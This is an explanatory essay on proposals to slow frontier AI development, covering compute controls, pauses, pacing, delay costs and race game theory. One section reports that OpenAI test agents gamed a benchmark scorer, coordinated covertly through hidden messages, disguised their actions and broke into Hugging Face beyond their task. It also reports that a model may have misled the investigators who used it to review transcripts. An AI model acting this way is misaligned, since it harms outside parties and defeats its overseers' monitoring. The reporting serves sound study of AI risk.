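# Can the world agree to slow frontier AI, and what happens if only some do?

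## What does it mean to slow frontier AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and several firms in China. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which these models become more capable. The heads of leading AI companies have asked for one since the summer of 2026, but the word covers proposals ranging from those that would stop the training of stronger models altogether to those that would barely change how fast they arrive.

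Some of the confusion about slowing frontier AI comes from mixing up development and adoption. Development is making more capable models, while adoption is putting existing models to use in an economy, a sector or a state. Stopping one does not stop the other. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expected major changes in the world even if models stopped improving that month. Their example was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a security project, faster than people could patch them.

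### How companies build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units. A training program adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called "weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Pre-training is usually the most expensive. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular purpose.

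Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. They rely on human judgments or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether the answer is right. The last stage, inference, happens each time someone runs the finished model to get an answer or an action.

It has become harder to separate making a model stronger from running it. Many models now write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better when they have more processing power for this. According to the Safety Report, earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A rule that capped only pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

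The pace of frontier AI development depends on compute, algorithms and talent. Compute is processing power, and a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips give only about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so most of that growth must come from companies spending more and training for longer. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the Safety Report by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so at 40 percent of that peak the site could perform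 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which is how Epoch AI defines software progress. The speed of this progress matters a lot for any slowdown, but estimates differ widely. An older estimate, covering 2012 to 2023, is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and estimates a yearly fall of roughly 16-fold to 60-fold. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors a halt to frontier development.) A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would, in two years, require about 10^25 at the older rate and less than 4 × 10^23 at the low end of the newer one. The newer figure describes how quickly followers can reach a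 level that others have already reached, not how quickly the frontier itself advances. Still, any fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive over time, at a rate that remains uncertain.

Talent is harder to count. The Safety Report lists specialized labor, along with data and compute, among the reasons a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Skilled researchers decide which experiments to run on the available chips and which results to trust, though AI has begun to replace their labor.

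### Why compute is the usual target of control

Algorithms are easy to copy, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, and very few companies can make good ones.

Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI companies buy, but it owns no chip factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Of these three near-monopolies, Nvidia's is by far the easiest for a buyer to get around. Google develops its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the American firm Broadcom, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the quarter before. TSMC manufactures TPUs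 too, so Google still depends on TSMC and ASML.

Huawei is making the main attempt to build a separate chip supply chain. It designs AI chips in China and relies largely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Export restrictions keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC uses older equipment, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His estimate is not neutral, because he argues for export controls and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies.

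A few governments allied with Washington could restrict most of the world's supply of AI chips on their own. They could not restrict the chips China makes for itself, which is one reason a global agreement needs Beijing. The same controls can also serve different goals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and use it as time to manage the risks. Beijing may see that more as the United States slowing China than as a general slowdown.

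Compute controls also have limits. The same chips train models and run them, so a cap on chips would slow adoption as well as development. The Safety Report says that developers can now spread training over several data centers, which makes them less dependent on one giant site. They can also use distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. Because it relies on a stronger model, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread frontier capabilities cheaply. Chip controls therefore constrain developers trying to build the world's most capable model more than those catching up.

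### Halt, pause, pacing and limits on use

A halt stops the training of more capable models until stated conditions are met, with no end date. In October 2025 a group of experts and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Superintelligence here has its older meaning, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. (The US administration has used the term for all AI since September 2026.)

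A time-limited pause stops the same activity for a set period. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The organizers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not calling for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. They suggested total training compute as a workable proxy for a model's power, so that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. They also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

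Pacing lets progress continue, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. For example, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this close to nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop.

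Unlike a halt, which is at least easy to define, "pacing" is loose enough to invite that complaint. IFP calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version, which would identify the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would be encouraged to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing capabilities. IFP notes that AI paced this way might still improve much faster than it does today. Pacing is therefore slow only compared with what would otherwise have happened, which outsiders cannot observe.

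Limits on use restrict what people may do with AI models without restricting development. The Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026, reported that ministers and UN officials there urged states to start negotiating in November on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could succeed completely without delaying the next frontier model.

News coverage often blurs the differences between these proposals. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause. But Favaro and Clark had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". They wanted the means of pausing in place before anyone had to decide whether to use it, and wrote that Anthropic expected to use the option if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

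### Recursive self-improvement

The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI centre on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with less and less human involvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence. AI companies began to publish related measurements in 2026.

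Anthropic's figures were the most detailed. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. The best result rose from about a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, a team of Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap under study, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

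These are a company's figures about its own product, from when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in them, along with a lot of sincere belief. Independent evidence is mixed. IFP points out that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup in overall capabilities as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own showed a new and steeper trend. In November the evaluation group METR published an assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and called the risk of still faster acceleration significant. But METR's conclusion is a subjective estimate for one laboratory, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It seems well established that AI now does a large share of AI research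 work, but it is much less clear how much faster the frontier moves as a result.

People who want a slowdown have clear reasons to focus on automated AI research. Human labor currently limits how fast that research can go. Favaro and Clark report that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI systems take over reviewing code and choosing experiments too, the pace will depend on compute and on how quickly those systems find efficiencies. Oversight could then fall behind, and a flaw in one model could pass into the next and grow. A slowdown that takes a year to negotiate might come several model generations too late.

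Recursive self-improvement also makes development harder to separate from adoption, because a model doing AI research is technically a finished model in use. This research can happen without a large training run, so a rule written only for training runs would not cover it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to exactly this kind of AI research by models.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

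The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused (Fortune, 2023). No leading laboratory paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the idea made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Support for a slowdown later grew over several months, in a sequence described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. *When AI builds itself* was published on June 4. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A week later, more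 than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Amodei's essay came out in September. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for speed limits.

### What "feasible" can mean

Favaro and Clark also say that a credible pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. They consider this harder than past arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. One company could stop alone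 immediately, but they think this would mostly change who leads.

A slowdown is technically feasible if its parties can define the restricted activity and detect it. It is politically feasible if the governments and companies it needs would sign, given what each stands to lose. It is durable if it still holds after chips have spread, algorithms have improved and the leaders who signed it have left office. An agreement can pass one of these tests and fail another. The United States and China could sign a pause that neither can verify. Or they could agree on a compute limit that inspectors can enforce in the first year, then find two years later that developing a banned capability takes only a tenth of the permitted compute, or less than a hundredth.

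## What would the world gain and lose by slowing down?

A slowdown would give the world more time before more capable AI arrives, but people would also wait longer for whatever good it can do, even if every country kept to the agreement. Supporters think the extra time is worth the wait because developers do not yet know how to make a highly capable model reliably do what they intend, a problem known as alignment. Opponents point to the diseases that would go uncured in the meantime and to the harm that enforcing a slowdown could do. Much of the dispute is over how much safer each extra year would make AI, which nobody has measured.

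### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, and he compares alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent. He thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though he gives no figure for the reduction.

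The same reasoning can favor slowing down later rather than now. If today's models teach researchers more than the models of 2023 did, next year's should teach them more still. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a burst of safety progress in the weeks and months after developers first have a system with full human-level abilities, because they can then test the system itself. In many of the cases he models, it is best to move fast until that point and then pause briefly before full deployment. But developers would have to recognize that point when they reached it, and then stop just when the commercial and military rewards for continuing were largest.

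Defenders also need time to prepare for new AI capabilities. When a new model can find software flaws, its developer can let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar, and IFP cites a US government program that provides 30 days of early access. Defending against biological threats is harder, because current models can already design working viral genomes and the human body can't be patched like software. But defenders also depend on capable AI. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyze an AI-driven break-in in July 2026, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that was a month old at the time.

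Governments are slower than either group. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. IFP says public pressure may push governments into blunt measures, such as a ban on new data centers, if serious harm occurs before they have a plan.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models had carried out that break-in. In July 2026 the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use one specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened next.

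Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not offer a way in. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there by creating folders with long names. Over about five days, some 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents then tried to deceive the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

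OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined anyway, though others refused. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. METR also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed contained disguised actions, all of them small tests.

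The damage was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models on its site, and it rebuilt the affected machines. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently linked to the benchmark, according to an account reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also took full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the events did not affect OpenAI customers' data. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August.

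Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He heads a rival company and does not show how he arrived at this forecast.

OpenAI's findings also support the view that the company needed to apply and improve its own safeguards, and that the rest of the industry did not need to slow down. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. The company already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the version it was running by late August, improved after it studied the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product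 cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100.

METR's experience casts some doubt on that view. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. The incident is good evidence that people's ability to supervise AI agents has fallen behind what the agents can do, but it does not show how long a slowdown would have to last to fix that.

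### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The faster capabilities grow, the less time researchers have for safety work at each stage. IFP finds good empirical evidence that AI is rapidly automating AI research, but thinks researchers understand much less about how far this speeds up progress or what risks it creates. The length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, because experiments would still need chips and each improvement may take more research effort than the last.

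Anthropic's benchmarks show a recent speedup, beginning with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's do not. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Epoch does find an earlier acceleration, which began with the first reasoning models, well before AI took over much of the research. The two may disagree partly because they count different models, since Mythos is not among those that set Epoch's frontier. The choice of tasks also matters, because the speedup may be weaker where a computer cannot easily check the answer, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*

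METR later assessed Anthropic and leaned towards the company's interpretation. According to Globaia's summary, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

Code output is a poorer guide. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that it still implies researchers have become more than twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the speed of progress. In the spring, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*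 that researchers' gains were probably too small to cause a large acceleration.

If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its pace and still improve its models about as fast as it did in 2025. A slowdown of that size would be easier to justify than a halt, because it would undo only the recent acceleration.

### What a year's delay costs

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so he accepts that people could die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.73 percent of the world's 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths but might also kill everyone. Delaying it by a year would then mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, since it would then save more than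 60 million lives on average.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| The risk of extinction without delay is 50 percent | 0.37 points |
| The risk of extinction without delay is 90 percent | 0.07 points |
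| AI gives each person it saves 10 more years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.18 points |
| Ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| The annual death rate is 2.5 percent, as in Bostrom's model | 2.5 points |

The higher the risk from AI without a delay, the less a one-year delay must reduce that risk to be worthwhile, because hurrying saves people from ordinary deaths only if the AI does not then kill them. If *p* is the risk without delay and *d* is the yearly death rate, the delay must cut the risk by roughly (1 − *p*) × *d*. A slow rollout of new medicines makes less difference than one might expect, because if cures arrive ten years after the AI that discovers them, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

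Bostrom first considers a starker choice, between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

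His later models account for safety improving during a delay. The best delay is then usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The wait is shorter if progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to distant years generally favors a longer delay, but it favors a shorter one if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones.

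Bostrom's assumed death rate deserves more attention than it has had. He treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant yearly death risk of one in 40, or 2.5 percent, more than three times the 0.73 percent of people who die each year now. Suppose AI carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At Bostrom's rate, waiting is not worthwhile even in the first year, whereas at 0.73 percent it is worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk has fallen to roughly 7 percent. The right answer for people now alive lies in between, because their death rate will rise as they age.

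In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent, while a critic in *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous* reads the paper as a set of excuses for the few people who would let 97 percent of humanity die to extend the lives of the rest. That reading goes too far, because Bostrom wrote in the paper's online discussion that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct standpoint, only as one part of a fuller view.

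In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls the omission of future people glaring. He runs a similar calculation for civilization as a whole, which faces other threats such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts their combined risk at about 0.1 percent a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI by slightly more than that. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. But he criticizes campaigners who would wait for near-certainty about safety, since the other threats continue in the meantime.

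### Harms that the calculation leaves out

These models assume that a slowdown works and does nothing except delay AI. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real one could go wrong, and one of the most serious is an overhang. If training stops but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first run after the pause could produce a much larger jump in capability than people have ever had to deal with. IFP says training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same chips would be at least 100 times as effective after a two-year pause. Pacing reduces the problem because models would keep improving in smaller steps. A halt would also have to cover research on algorithms, which Carlsmith thinks is hard to restrict in a way that others can verify.

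Somebody also has to enforce the limits, and Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it would concentrate power in the enforcer. Bostrom warns of a drift towards totalitarian control, and of national security exemptions that would move AI work into the military. An unrestrained race can concentrate power as well. IFP describes a company that automates its research and keeps the strongest models for itself, so its lead over everyone else keeps growing. Both dangers are speculative, but governments already have armies and police, so a badly designed enforcement body seems harder to undo than a company's lead.

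Finally, slowing down could give authoritarian states an advantage. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. Epoch's index suggests a shorter lead, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026 and OpenAI had passed that score in March. By either estimate, a one-year stop by American companies alone would use up the whole lead. A slowdown that China also observed would not use it up, which is why Amodei wants governments to attempt global coordination while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

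## Why might rivals race even if both would rather slow down?

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would lose ground to the other. Each might still refuse because it cannot be sure the other would slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this fear is enough to cause a race.

### Two players and two choices

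Suppose two countries must each choose whether to slow or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the country making the choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 1 |

Racing brings a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, because the racer gets the technology first, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research institute RAND, devised this game in 1950, and it was later named the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Promises don't help, since a country that believes its rival's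 promise to slow still does better by racing.

Now suppose that a country racing alone cuts corners on safety, and that an unsafe AI also harms the country that built it. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each country now does better by slowing if its rival slows (3 rather than 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

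A stag hunt has two equilibria, mutual slowing and mutual racing, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above 50 percent. Two governments that both want a slowdown could therefore end up racing because each thinks the other probably will.

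Detection can sustain an agreement even in the first game. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and that both countries then race. Cheating brings 4 if unnoticed and 1 if caught, for an average of 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the agreement brings 3, so mutual slowing holds when 3 is greater than 4 − 3*d*, or when *d* is above one third. Inspectors could miss almost two cheats in three and still deter cheating. However, detection does not get both countries to start slowing. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing.

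The example also assumes that a cheat loses its whole head start when inspectors catch it. If it kept enough of its lead to make the outcome worth 2, *d* would have to be above one half to deter cheating. If it kept enough to make the outcome worth 3, no inspection system could deter cheating. How early inspectors notice a violation may therefore matter as much as how often they do.

Countries also make this choice more than once. If they repeat the first game, and one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, mutual slowing holds as long as the chance of another round is always above one third. But a race to build a decisive technology may have a last round. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that invest repeatedly until one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that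 can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. When AGI seems far off, the countries can sustain restraint if steady development benefits them more in the meantime than a mutual race would. When it seems close, the threat of later retaliation deters cheating much less, so restraint may be harder to sustain if countries wait until the danger is obvious before negotiating.

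### How careless does a race become?

Besides choosing whether to slow down or race, developers can take more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and many later models extend it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

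A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, the losing teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Giving up a little safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. In equilibrium the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and *μ* is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, each team chooses full safety. Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the safety level. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because cutting corners then has less effect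 on who wins.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams always raise the risk when teams know either no team's capability or every team's. When each team knows only its own, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters enough. At *μ* = 10 and full enmity, for example, the probability of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

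More surprisingly, knowledge is dangerous. The race is safest when nobody knows any capabilities. When everyone knows them all, the leading team has to worry only about the team just behind it, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A narrow lead therefore leaves almost no room for caution. (Full openness is not always the worst case: with low enmity and a low *μ*, it can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.)

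This result concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are, whereas an agreement to slow down requires knowledge of what they are doing. A foreign inspector could in principle confirm that an AI laboratory has stopped training new models without revealing how good its existing ones are, so the result doesn't necessarily count against allowing such inspections.

The same result gives some support to people who want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024, much as IFP does now, that a lead buys time for safety. In the model, a team takes no risks if its lead is at least *e*. But leads in the model are random, while real countries have to race for them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to start a preventive war, and Washington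 to still want a safety regime once it is ahead.

The country that is behind may be the more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners because a gamble may be its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

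Chinese companies are months behind the American frontier, so China looks much more like a capable laggard than a weak one. If the rivalry is bitter enough, export controls that keep China slightly behind could make the race more dangerous. Whether it is that bitter is a political judgment outside the scope of the model. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can partly or wholly defeat their purpose, because states may respond by deploying riskier technology they would otherwise have avoided.

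### Which game describes the AI race?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team builds AI, so its model can show how careless a race becomes but not whether the rivals would agree to stop. Abraham and colleagues address that question more directly with a model in which each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents disasters such as losing control of the AI. A country developing at the normal rate has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

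If a country accelerates while its rival holds back, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than the shared cost *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the race is a stag hunt. For example, if winning is worth 10 more than losing and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 2, so countries can sustain mutual restraint only if they put the shared cost above 2. Accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because in this model the second racer adds no danger. If it did, a country might have reason to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

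*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the common assumption that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. By its calculation, racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, where *W* is the value of winning with a safe AI, *D* is the harm from losing control of the AI and *q* is the probability of losing control. This means *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, *q* must be below 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, *q* must be below 10 percent, and some heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk at least that high.

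How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the limit, but it does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will slow down. Suppose that *q* is 20 percent, that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should slow when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be more than 62 percent sure. Both cases are stag hunts, but an agreement would be considerably harder to reach in the second.

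The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if it does use them, its rival can strike back. If building superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that discovers its rival's project too late cannot retaliate. Ash's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe must be well above 50 percent depends on how bad one thinks losing control would be. But his point about retaliation still holds, because it is another form of the late-detection problem.

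Readers of the essay also disputed the payoffs. One pointed out that a leader might value winning very highly if safe superintelligence could prevent death from ageing. Many of Bostrom's results on the harm from delay depend on the same possibility. People disagree, too, about how bad a rival's victory would be, since even a hostile winner might share many of the loser's values. Two people could therefore accept the same estimate of the risk and still think they are playing different games.

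*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it irrational. A government that wants to race must believe that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and must assume that other governments believe this too. But a rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project was complete. Racing would avoid this danger only if rivals were unaware of the stakes, which contradicts the argument for racing; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large; or if rivals thought they could still win, which would mean that victory was far from certain.

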